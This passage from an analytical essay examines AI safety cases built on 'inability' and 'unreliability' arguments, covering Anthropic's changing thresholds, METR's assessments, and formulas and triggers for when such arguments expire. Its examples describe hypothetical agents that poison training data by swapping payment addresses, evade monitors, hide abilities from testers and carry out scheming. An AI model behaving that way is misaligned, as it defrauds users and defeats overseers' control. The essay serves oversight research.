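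Part of that evidence weakened within months. In November 2025, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro succeeded almost every time on three of the situational-awareness tasks, which no earlier model had solved consistently. On the stealth tasks, it performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro. If scheming requires both skills, a lack of stealth would be enough to support the argument, but the argument would then depend on the five stealth tasks instead of all sixteen.

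### AI research and the changing threshold

Anthropic's claims about AI research are harder to follow because the company changed what it was claiming. Its first policy had a threshold for self-replication. The table traces that threshold and its successors, based on Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and the company's notes on each version.

| Version | Change | Anthropic's reason |
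|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Replication became a checkpoint that prompts more testing, and a threshold for advancing AI development was added | Replication at the level first considered did not justify stronger safeguards |
| March 2025 | The AI research threshold was split into automating entry-level research and dramatically speeding up progress | To clarify which abilities required which safeguards |
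| February 2026 | A full rewrite described AI that packs two years of progress into one | One company's promises could not control the risk from the whole industry |
| April 2026 | The doubling had to be in AI progress, not in researchers' productivity | Readers had found the wording ambiguous |
| July 2026 | Steady or slowing progress would not count, however much AI contributed | The threshold was meant to detect the start of rapid self-improvement |

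On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic stated that Opus 4.6 could not do the work that the entry-level threshold described. It also admitted that ruling this out confidently was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. To avoid relying on that judgment alone, it had already promised to write a sabotage report for each new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

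Models were passing most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the company's case rested heavily on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. The February Risk Report nevertheless concluded that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low.

METR (2026) found that evidence inadequate. The survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The argument also left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if the original report, including the survey, had been the only evidence. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after Opus 4.6 was released, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. The claim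 was probably true, but much of the evidence for it arrived after the model was in use.

The rewritten policy no longer has an entry-level threshold. Under the July 2026 wording, a model crosses the research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to about five times the cost. The threshold is also met if the company observes or expects progress at double the fastest sustained rate it achieved without much help from AI, and the increase is plausibly due in large part to automation. An unreliability argument applies mainly to the first test, because a model that loses track halfway through every long project could still help people enough to meet the second.

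### METR's assessment and the end of the claim

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

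METR then spent eleven weeks examining the company's work, studying internal data on models, computing and employees and interviewing about 15 people. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

The figure behind this conclusion is imprecise. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the result was 1.4. This could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low, or that it tunes its models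 to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration, although other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Public models may also give outsiders the wrong impression. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that public models alone could suggest ordinary progress apart from one jump in the spring of 2026, and that only the unreleased models made the acceleration clear.

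METR published the assessment on 5 November together with its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. That same week, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, read the published version and concluded that the company had already met it.

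Cotra also argues that doubling the pace of progress requires a much larger gain in researchers' output. An example in Anthropic's policy shows why. Suppose that in a normal year training computation triples and better methods triple what the company gets from it, for a ninefold gain. Two years' progress in one would be an 81-fold gain. If computation still only triples, better methods have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which would normally take three years.

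Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing budget grows no faster than usual, speeding up methods threefold requires about nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty in the first step, Cotra estimates a range of four to nine times. She raises her estimate to about ten because faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times.

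These figures are for people working with AI, so they don't contradict Epoch AI's finding in October that models could not invent a good training method on their own. An inability argument that covers only what a model can do alone would not have accounted for the change.

On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. In a document dated the day before, the company had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts an expected doubling. But the public claim that AI had not doubled the pace of progress had lasted less than three months.

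Once a model crosses the threshold, the policy requires outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers it. Anthropic also plans to keep and analyse comprehensive logs of its AI development, test its models systematically for misalignment, and pursue ambitious security research. It recommends that all developers at this level make a strong argument that outsiders, employees and the models themselves will not cause a catastrophe, but it does not promise to meet that standard itself if its competitors do not.

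### Four ways a claim can end

The claims ended in four ways, sometimes in combination. Developers announced that a model had crossed a threshold, found that their tests were saturated, redefined the threshold, or replaced the inability argument with a different one.

| Inability claim | Type of ending | What took its place |
|---|---|---|
| Models are well below the weapons threshold | Argument replaced, May 2025 | Filters, monitoring and security |
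| Opus 4 is too unreliable for long sabotage | Argument replaced for newer models, by February 2026 | Mainly evidence about alignment, then a claim about covert ability |
| Models fall short of the replication threshold | Threshold redefined, October 2024 | A checkpoint for further testing |
| Models can't automate entry-level AI research | Tests saturated, then threshold redefined, February 2026 | A staff survey, then a threshold based mainly on the pace of progress |
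| AI has not doubled the pace of progress | Threshold crossed, November 2026 | Logging, security work and outside review |

Only the last of these five claims ended with the company announcing that it had crossed a threshold. Someone who waited for such announcements would have missed the end of the other four, including the one most directly about unreliability.

Test saturation is easy to overlook because the developer loses evidence for a claim but doesn't have to withdraw it. In August 2026, Axios quoted Anthropic as saying that it was less confident than before in its assessment of an unreleased model, because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low".

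Replacing an argument can be an improvement. When Anthropic applied the weapons safeguards to Opus 4, it added protection before it had proof that it was needed. The argument about sabotage changed more gradually. Anthropic first cited unreliability as a general reason for confidence, and later used it to support a claim about the tests. A reader would have had to compare successive reports to notice the change.

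Redefinition is the most disputed way for an inability claim to end. Anthropic's reasons for it in 2024 were largely technical. Tests fixed in advance might miss new dangers or trigger too early, and testing methods quickly went out of date. The company also dropped the sixfold safety margin because it did not think the science was good enough to determine how large the margin should be. That uncertainty is a fair reason not to trust a particular number, but it usually calls for a larger margin.

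The 2026 rewrite had more to do with competition. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It also found that fixed lists of safeguards for future models were too rigid. GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, thought it better for a company to be honest about its limits than to keep promises it would not follow in practice. It valued the new Risk Reports, although they rely largely on self-reporting, but worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

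The narrower definition in the July 2026 rewording can leave out large speedups from AI. If progress would have fallen to half its usual pace without AI, and AI brought it back to normal, AI would have doubled the pace but the threshold would not be met. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might continue unchanged, whereas the threshold is meant to identify self-reinforcing progress. But the company would still depend on AI for half its research progress, and a model that tried to sabotage that research would have just as many opportunities.

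A redefinition can also leave an earlier question unanswered. In February 2026, Anthropic said it could barely rule out that a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher. Two weeks later, it replaced its policy. The new policy, which Anthropic said was still in force in December, does not require the company to say when it can no longer rule this out.

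## How to write an inability argument with an end date

A developer can write an inability argument so that readers know in advance how long it should hold and what would refute it. Four designs published in 2024 and 2025 provide most of what this requires. Two of them limit the argument to a fixed period, but neither bases the length of that period on evidence.

### From a broad claim to a test result

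Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, start with a broad claim about hacking and divide it into narrower claims until a test result can support each one. One branch of their template runs like this:

1. Deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
2. It poses no unacceptable risk through conventional attacks, the kinds that defenders already understand.
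3. It can't raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical national infrastructure, such as a power grid.
4. It can't raise the non-expert to an apprentice's score on two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, one for finding weaknesses and one for exploiting them.
5. In a particular test set-up, the score stayed below the apprentice's.

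Claim 3 is a risk model, which combines an attacker, a method and a target. Goemans and colleagues advise developers to test at least the easiest risk models, because a system that fails at those is unlikely to manage harder ones. The challenges in claim 4 are the proxy tasks. Ideally, the developer sets the pass mark by measuring how well people at each skill level do without the system. For claim 5, testers might let the system work alone or with some human oversight, or measure how much it helps people.

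Each step down the branch also needs a supporting claim, for example that the challenges predict success in real attacks, or that the testers got the system's best performance. Goemans and colleagues list "defeaters", doubts that could undermine these claims. Governments may keep some attack methods secret, so the risk models may omit them. Testers under commercial pressure may choose tasks that the system does badly. Attackers may have better training data than the testers. To guard against this last defeater, the template recommends a cautious pass mark, so that some improvement after release would not make the system dangerous.

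As written, the branch mainly tests for missing skills. A developer could turn it into an unreliability argument by keeping the structure but replacing the short challenges with long attacks. Goemans and colleagues note that testers can usually convert even a complex simulated network into a capture-the-flag challenge. If only a complete attack can reach the flag, the result in claim 5 becomes the share of runs in which the system completes the attack.

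The template includes a procedure for revising the safety case when threats change, but it has no end date. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) goes further, with reusable templates for updating a case as the system changes and for accepting a risk that stays below a threshold.

### Limiting the claim to a period

Clymer and colleagues' standard inability argument explicitly requires that the system stay unable to do the proxy tasks throughout the deployment window, even as it learns or people modify it. They imagine a system that can't develop a biological weapon when it is released, but then trains on hundreds of conversations with biology professors and works out the missing steps. A developer who wants to extend the window needs a new assessment, as companies in other industries do to renew a certificate.

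Clymer and colleagues offer two ways to support this premise. The developer can keep testing the system after release, which helps only if nobody has stolen the model, since the developer can't withdraw a stolen copy. The developer can also forecast the system's abilities and show that a comfortable safety margin remains.

Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, include the time period in the top claim of their example, which says that an agent poses no unacceptable risk "within its 1 year lifetime". They give no reason for choosing a year. The imaginary agent builds training data for other models inside an AI company, and it can do tasks that would take a research engineer six to eight hours. The danger is that it might poison the data. For example, it could replace some of the payment addresses in a set of sample invoices with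 its own, so that a customer's model later sends it money.

The inability branch of this safety case assumes that the developer has listed every ability that could lead to the harm, that its tests cover all of them, that the tests are realistic enough to predict what the agent would do in use, and that the testers came close to the agent's best performance. To support the last assumption, the developer trains the model on a random half of the tests and scores it on the other half, which makes it harder for the model to hide an ability. The developer then tells the agent to carry out the invoice attack in a simulation. The agent succeeds about half the time, so the inability argument fails and the developer has to rely on control.

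The agent's unreliability still lowers the final figure. Automated monitoring and human reviewers together miss about 1.5% of attacks, and the agent fails at half of those, which leaves a risk of about 0.75%. If the agent stopped making mistakes and the monitoring still worked as well, the risk would only double, to about 1.5%, although a more capable agent may also become better at evading the monitoring. If the developer relied on unreliability alone, the risk could rise from a few per cent to nearly 100%. Unreliability is therefore safer to use as one factor in a control argument than as the whole case.

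### Putting a number on confidence

Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as either true or false. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to attach probabilities to part of the same template. They chose the claim that the developer would detect a new kind of attack and take the system offline within seven days, which requires all seven of its components to hold. They gave the components illustrative probabilities of 60% to 90%. Multiplying these gave the claim a 17% chance of holding. A more cautious method, which adds up the doubt about each component, gave it a zero chance.

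To be 95% confident in the claim, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each component. Barrett and colleagues thought this would be extremely difficult, and the claim is only a small part of a full safety case. An unreliability argument has the same problem. If its five premises are independent, a developer needs about 99% confidence in each to be 95% confident in all of them. With 90% confidence in each, overall confidence is 59%.

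Part of the problem is that every extra uncertain claim lowers the total confidence, so a more thorough safety case can look weaker than a careless one. The calculation also assumes that the components are independent and ignores the possibility that several arguments support the same claim. Barrett and colleagues therefore think such numbers are more useful for "what if" comparisons between versions of a case than as absolute measures of confidence.

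They also suggest what developers can do without a trustworthy total. People inside and outside the company can search for defeaters, using a checklist of common reasoning errors. The developer can then rank the defeaters by how likely each is to be correct, how much it matters and how much work it would take to investigate.

Barrett and colleagues estimated the likelihood of each defeater through a Delphi exercise, a structured way of pooling expert judgments, with language models in place of the human experts. The exercise produced estimates of a 73% chance that attackers' own training data would undermine the tests and a 67% chance that commercial incentives would discourage a shutdown. These estimates are reproducible, which helps outside reviewers, but they may still be inaccurate. Barrett and colleagues think the most realistic aim may be for developers and regulators to reach a detailed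 shared understanding of the risks.

They also suggest that the developer put a probability in the claim, for example that the chance of harm above a stated number of deaths is no more than a stated percentage. This suits unreliability arguments particularly well, because they already depend on a success rate, and stating the highest acceptable rate makes the claim easier to test.

### What an unreliability argument has to state

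A developer who adapts these designs to an unreliability argument has to add five statements:

- how long the harmful task would take a skilled person
- what success rate would already be dangerous
- how many attempts the argument allows for
- how fast the developer expects the model's time horizon to grow
- which findings would defeat the argument.

The developer should estimate the length of the shortest version of the harmful task that would still cause the harm, leaving out any steps that a person or an ordinary program could do. It also helps to estimate this length in the same way as the lengths of the test tasks. If the developer overestimates every length by the same factor, the errors cancel, because the end date depends only on the ratio of the harmful task's length to the model's horizon.

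The success rate at which an AI becomes dangerous depends on how severe the harm would be. Ord notes that METR reports 50% horizons because they are the easiest to estimate reliably, so the choice of 50% is no reason to regard a lower success rate as safe. Even a 1% chance of success might be far too high for an attack that could kill thousands of people, though 50% might be tolerable for a minor fraud.

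The acceptable success rate per attempt falls as the number of attempts grows. If the developer will accept a total chance P of at least one success over n independent attempts, each attempt can have a success probability of at most 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n). For example, to keep the total chance below 10% over 20 attempts, the success rate per attempt has to stay below about 0.5%.

The right trend to use depends on what the safety case covers. METR's doubling times describe successive new models, so they suit a service whose model the developer keeps upgrading. A single model with fixed weights doesn't improve along that trend, but outsiders may find better tools for it or train it further, so its developer needs to forecast those improvements instead.

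The defeating findings should be specific enough that the developer can't easily explain them away later. Examples include a single complete run of a test task as long as the harmful one, a new scaffold that doubles the model's time horizon, a doubling time shorter than the range the developer assumed, or evidence that attackers can make more attempts than the argument allows.

With these additions, the top claim might read: "Until the stated date, an attacker who makes one attempt has less than a 10% chance of using this service to complete an attack that would take a skilled person 200 hours."

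### An illustration of the end date

In a hypothetical safety case, a developer offers an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and the harmful task would take a skilled person 200 hours. The developer upgrades the agent as new models appear and expects its horizon to double every 3.6 months, the pace in METR's November update.

The harmful task is five times as long as the horizon, so the horizon has to double log₂ 5 = 2.32 times before the agent has an even chance of completing it. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, this takes 2.32 × 3.6 = 8.4 months. The interval for the doubling time is 2.1 to 4.9 months, which gives a range of 4.9 to 11.4 months.

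This generously assumes that the tests found the agent's best performance and that a success rate below 50% would not be dangerous. Better tools or a larger computing budget might double the measured horizon to 80 hours, which would use up one of the 2.32 doublings and leave 4.8 months.

If a 10% success rate is already dangerous, the developer has to convert the 50% horizon into a 10% horizon. Under the half-life model, the 10% horizon is ln 0.1 / ln 0.5 = 3.32 times as long, or 133 hours. It reaches 200 hours after 0.59 doublings, or 2.1 months. With both changes, the 10% horizon is already 266 hours, so the argument has expired before the developer can use it.

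| Assumptions | Doublings left | Months left at 3.6 months per doubling | Range for 2.1 to 4.9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success is dangerous | 2.32 | 8.4 | 4.9 to 11.4 |
| Same, but elicitation could double the horizon | 1.32 | 4.8 | 2.8 to 6.5 |
| 10% success is dangerous | 0.59 | 2.1 | 1.2 to 2.9 |
| 10% is dangerous and elicitation could double the horizon | none | expired | expired |

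The general formula is

months left = D × log₂(L / (H × E × R))

Here D is the doubling time in months, L is the length of the harmful task, and H is the measured 50% horizon. E is the factor by which better elicitation could lengthen the horizon, and R converts the 50% horizon into the horizon at the dangerous success rate. If the result is negative, the argument has already expired.

The table covers only a single attempt. Under the half-life model, the agent in the third row has a 3% chance of completing the task today. Three independent attempts would raise the chance of at least one success to 9%, and a fourth would raise it to 12%. If the developer will accept a total chance of at most 10%, the argument already fails for an attacker with four attempts, even though it seemed to have two months left.

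### Safety margins

Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers measure a safety margin by testing a model on easier versions of the dangerous task. The margin is the gap in difficulty between what the model can do and what would be dangerous. For an unreliability argument, the easier versions can be shorter ones. In the illustration, the harmful task takes 200 hours and the horizon is 40 hours, so the margin is fivefold.

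A single fivefold margin has to cover measurement error, better elicitation, success rates below 50% and later progress. In the illustration, the elicitation allowance uses up one doubling and the 10% success rate uses up 1.73. The total of 2.73 is more than the 2.32 doublings in a fivefold margin. A developer who uses the whole margin to dismiss each concern separately is counting it several times.

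Developers can also start with the window they want and calculate the margin they need. Suppose a developer allows for elicitation to double the horizon, regards a 10% success rate as dangerous, and wants a six-month window. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the harmful task has to be at least 2 × 3.32 × 3.17 = 21 times as long as the measured horizon. For a 200-hour task, the horizon at the start of the window can be at most about nine and a half hours. If horizons double every 2.1 months, it can be at most about four hours.

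METR's figure for GPT-6 Astra is about a working week. With these allowances, a developer of a model at that level could make a six-month unreliability argument only about tasks that would take a skilled person at least 840 hours, or about 21 working weeks.

### Which assumptions drive the date

Uncertainty about the length of the harmful task can matter more than uncertainty about the doubling time. If the developer's estimate of 200 hours could be wrong by a factor of four, as some of METR's estimates were, the true length could be anywhere from 50 to 800 hours. The 8.4 months in the first row could therefore be anywhere from 1.2 to 15.6 months, a much wider range than the one produced by uncertainty about the doubling time.

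The doubling time also matters less as the margin shrinks, because the time left is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings left. In the last row of the table, the argument fails whatever the doubling time. A developer with little margin will therefore learn more from better tests and a more careful estimate of the task's length than from a better forecast of the trend.

The developer has to measure the horizon on tasks like the harmful one. If the 40-hour horizon came from software tasks and the agent's horizon on the harmful kind of task were only 4 hours, the argument would last a year longer. If the agent were better at the harmful kind of task than at software, the argument would expire sooner.

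The half-life model affects the result only when the dangerous success rate differs from 50%, but in those cases it can determine whether the argument still holds. Ord said it was unknown whether the model applied to other sets of tasks, and he has since dropped its assumption of a constant failure rate. Zhao cites estimates of 0.6 to 0.9 for the Weibull shape parameter k in leading AI models, where a value of 1 means a constant rate. The next table applies these k values, and a METR-style curve with β set to 1, to the same 40-hour horizon and 200-hour task.

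| Curve | 10% horizon | Chance of completing the task today | Months until 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life model | 133 hours | 3% | 2.1 |
| Weibull, k = 0.9 | 152 hours | 5% | 1.4 |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 296 hours | 16% | expired |
| METR's curve, β = 1 | 360 hours | 17% | expired |

The half-life model gives the latest end date of the four. A developer who uses it because it is simple is making the most lenient choice, and the data don't clearly favour it. It is a reasonable rough guide for showing that an argument has expired, since the other curves here give earlier dates, but a poor basis for claiming that one hasn't.

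The choice of curve also affects how much repeated attempts add. On METR's curve, one attempt at the 200-hour task succeeds 17% of the time, so two independent attempts would have a 31% chance of at least one success. But if each task has its own constant failure rate, Zhao's result implies that two runs of the same task both succeed as often as one run succeeds on a task twice as long, which here is 9% of the time. The chance of at least one success is then only 24%. An attacker who can move to a new target after each failure still has a 31% chance.

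### Do such dates give false precision?

These calculations could make guesses look like measurements. Goemans and colleagues rejected a numerical risk threshold for this reason, arguing that connecting test results to one would suggest a rigour that the field doesn't yet have. Balesni and colleagues also expected numerical risk estimates to be badly calibrated, but they thought that writing the risk as a product of probabilities helped to organise the reasoning.

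Experience with forecasts supports the objection. When Cotra made her January 2026 forecast, horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year. At that pace, the longest horizon would have taken about eight months to grow from five hours to 12. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours two and a half months after the previous record-holder came out. In the illustration, one jump of that size would use up more than half of the fivefold margin.

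Even the present horizon can be too uncertain to set an end date. If the 40-hour horizon in the illustration were as uncertain as METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, the true figure could be from 18 to 220 hours. The argument might have 12.6 months left, or it might have expired already, even if the model were dangerous only once it reached a 50% success rate.

However, the uncertainty remains even if the date is left out. A safety case without an end date still presents the system as safe to use, and readers can't tell when to stop believing it. A round number chosen without a calculation isn't more cautious either. The one-year lifetime in the example by Balesni and colleagues is longer than even the most favourable period in the illustration's first table.

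The calculation is also one of the "what if" comparisons that Barrett and colleagues recommend. Reviewers who disagree about whether a system is safe can use it to find out whether they disagree about the length of the task, the success rate that counts as dangerous or the pace of progress. In the illustration, lowering that success rate from 50% to 10% makes the argument expire more than six months earlier, so a developer who hasn't stated the rate has left out one of the most important parts of the argument.

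The objection is therefore a good reason to publish a range and the assumptions behind it, rather than nothing. If the date is too early, the developer only has to repeat some tests that the system would have passed, but if it is too late, people may rely on the argument for months after the system has become dangerous. A developer should therefore use the earliest date that reasonable assumptions produce, and treat it as the deadline for a new assessment, not as a promise that the system is safe until then. If the argument has already expired under some reasonable assumptions, the developer needs a control argument from the first day of deployment.

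## How to monitor the argument and when to withdraw it

An unreliability argument can fail before its end date, for example if someone publishes a better scaffold a week after release. So the developer has to keep checking the argument's assumptions and decide in advance what to do if one fails. Engineers in older industries have maintained safety cases for decades, with mixed results.

### Practice in older industries

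A safety case can fill many volumes, so an engineer who replaces a part or gets a new test result may not know which conclusions relied on the old one. Tim Kelly and John McDermid addressed this problem in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* (2001). They drew the safety case as a diagram that links each claim to the evidence and assumptions beneath it. The engineer marks the item that a change calls into question, then follows the links upwards to find every claim that might fail. Somebody then decides which of those claims still hold, and repairs the rest by gathering new evidence, narrowing the claim or changing the system.

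British nuclear operators also review their safety cases on a schedule, normally every ten years. They compare the plant with modern standards, examine how its parts have aged, and take account of accidents and near misses since the last review.

The Nimrod disaster shows the danger of treating past service as proof of safety. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had drawn up a safety case for the fleet in the preceding years. The Nimrod Review (2009), by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that this work was undermined by a general belief that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The safety case missed serious design flaws, some of which came from modifications made during those 30 years.

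An AI developer would make the same mistake by arguing that its service must be harmless because customers have used it for a year without a disaster. The service may now run a different model with different tools, in which case much of that year's experience was with a different system.

Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases used to rubber-stamp a decision. They defend a tradition in which work on the safety case begins with development and continues until the system goes out of service.

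Kelly and McDermid's method suits AI well, because an unreliability argument has a few premises that depend on identifiable measurements. The ten-year interval does not suit AI, because the longest time horizon METR measured grew from minutes to about a working week between 2023 and 2026. Engineers also know roughly how a pipe corrodes, while AI developers have repeatedly misjudged how fast models would improve.

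Another difference is the boundary of the system. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that engineers usually first separate the parts the designer controls from the environment, then argue that the system is safe under stated conditions. They also tend to consider intended use rather than attack. An unreliability argument about misuse is about an attacker, who may add tools the developer has never seen, so the developer has to monitor things outside its own system, such as new scaffolds and the methods criminals use.

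### Dynamic safety cases

Carmen Cârlan and colleagues proposed a way to automate part of this maintenance in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024). They borrowed two tools from the self-driving car industry. One is the safety performance indicator, a measurement attached to a claim, with a limit beyond which the claim no longer holds. The other is a way of writing the argument so that a program can compare it with the current state of the system. When the argument no longer matches the system, the program flags the affected claims for people to revise. Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated the approach on a template for arguments about hacking.

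In a hypothetical example, a developer claims that an attacker who makes one attempt has less than a 10% chance of using the developer's agent to complete an attack that would take a skilled person 200 hours. The agent's 50% time horizon on hacking tasks is 5 hours. The developer uses METR's type of curve with β set to 1, so the 10% horizon is nine times the 50% horizon. It also assumes that outsiders could double the horizon with better tools. The claim therefore holds only while the measured 50% horizon stays below 200 / (9 × 2) = 11.1 hours.

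1. Someone publishes a new scaffold. The developer has promised to repeat its tests whenever a widely used scaffold appears, and the measured horizon rises from 5 hours to 12.
2. A program compares the result with the limit of 11.1 hours and marks the claim about the horizon as failed.
3. The program follows the links upwards and reopens the claim about the attacker's chance of success. It also reopens the end date and any other claim that relied on the same tests.
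4. A named reviewer has a week to look for faults in the test. Until then, the developer restricts long hacking tasks on the service.
5. If the result stands, the developer narrows the claim, replaces the argument or withdraws the agent.

With a 12-hour horizon, the formula gives a 5.7% chance of success, which is still below 10%. The claim fails only because of the allowance for better tools, which would raise the chance to 10.7%. Even if the new scaffold was the improvement the developer had allowed for, it is a poor reason to drop the allowance, because it more than doubled the horizon and the next one may extend it further. The developer should decide whether to keep the allowance after a new scaffold before the result comes in, when it has less at stake.

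The developer can monitor the other premises by tracking how often the agent repairs planted errors, how many attempts suspicious accounts make, and whether a program can now do some steps of the attack.

False alarms are a problem for any such system. If a monthly test wrongly crosses its limit 5% of the time, the developer has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Repeating the test after an alarm is safer than raising the limit, which the developer may be tempted to do. If both results have to cross the limit and the errors are independent, the chance of a false alarm in a year falls to about 3%. But this also makes a real change easier to miss, so temporary restrictions should start at the first alarm.

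Automatic checks can't find a danger that nobody thought to measure. Cârlan and colleagues accept that getting the original argument right is still the most important task, particularly for severe risks.

### How early to set the trigger

A review trigger at exactly 11.1 hours would leave no time to act. If the developer tests every i months, needs r months to respond, and expects horizons to double every D months, the trigger should be no higher than

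limit / 2^((i + r) / D)

The next table applies this to the example, with one month to respond and a doubling time of 3.6 months.

| Time between tests | Highest safe trigger |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 7.6 hours |
| 3 months | 5.1 hours |
| 6 months | 2.9 hours |

The agent starts with a horizon of 5 hours. If the developer keeps upgrading it and tests monthly, it reaches the trigger after about two months. With tests every three months, it is almost at the trigger at release. With tests every six months, the developer cannot safely use the argument.

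Regular tests also miss sudden jumps that happen between them, such as the one from the new scaffold, so the developer needs to test both on a schedule and after certain events.

### What companies and laws require

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of company policies from 2025, notes that developers typically plan to test models before deployment, during training and after deployment. The details vary a good deal.

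In the July 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promises to "publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months". Each report describes the company's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication, so an assessment can be about seven months old when the next report replaces it. If horizons doubled every 3.6 months, they would grow nearly fourfold in that time.

Anthropic must produce an analysis between reports in two cases. The first is when it publicly releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has publicly analysed. The second is when it finds that a model in use inside the company could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, and it then has 30 days to produce the analysis. Neither case covers a new scaffold for an old model.

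From October 2024, Anthropic's earlier policy required the company to reassess its models after a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) or six months of improvements made after the original training. The second limit had been three months, but Anthropic found that assessing models so often left its staff too little time to test thoroughly and improve their methods. Under its first framework, from 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning.

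Numbers like these are a poor guide to unreliability, because a scaffold can change a model's horizon without further training. But outsiders can at least argue about whether a model has passed a number, while they have little hope of showing that a company should have judged its own model "significantly more capable".

Google DeepMind also sets alert thresholds below the level it considers dangerous, which gives it time to respond. When a model reaches an alert threshold, "the response plan will be reviewed and approved" by bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council, according to a passage from its 2025 framework in *All the lab's AI safety plans*. The passage sets no deadline for that decision.

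OpenAI has several overlapping sets of rules. OpenAI (2026) describes its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (August 2026) reported that the company was rewriting its safety rules because they were out of date. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets European and Californian rules. It covers OpenAI's released models and, for the risk that a model might evade oversight, some that the company uses internally.

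In September 2026, OpenAI added training guidelines. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* states that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, staff who find a new problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a security flaw, must begin the procedure for pausing every affected run.

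The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to what an unreliability argument needs. A company that signs it has to explain why a model's risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. It must update its report if it has reason to think that something has seriously undermined the explanation, such as one of the stated conditions, a serious incident, new doubts about the tests, or a change in the model's abilities or use. The code mentions further training, new tools and larger computing budgets. If the company makes such a change on purpose, it has to finish updating the report before it releases the change.

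The code also requires a review at least every six months for a company's most capable models. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has promised to reassess its reports on this schedule and to revise them if further training changes a model's abilities or new integrations raise the risk.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, regulates disclosure more than the content of the argument. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. They must also publish a report with each new or substantially modified frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The framework must describe the criteria that trigger an update, but each developer chooses those criteria.

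| Rules | Regular review | Events that require action sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Risk Report every three to six months | Release of a significantly more capable model, or an internal model with significantly greater risk |
| OpenAI's training guidelines | Before starting or continuing a frontier run | A problem that could invalidate the safety case |
| EU Code of Practice | At least every six months for the most capable models | A stated condition, a change in ability or use, a serious incident, or doubts about the tests |
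| SB 53 | Framework at least once a year | A new or substantially modified model, or a critical safety incident |

### Claims that lapse by default

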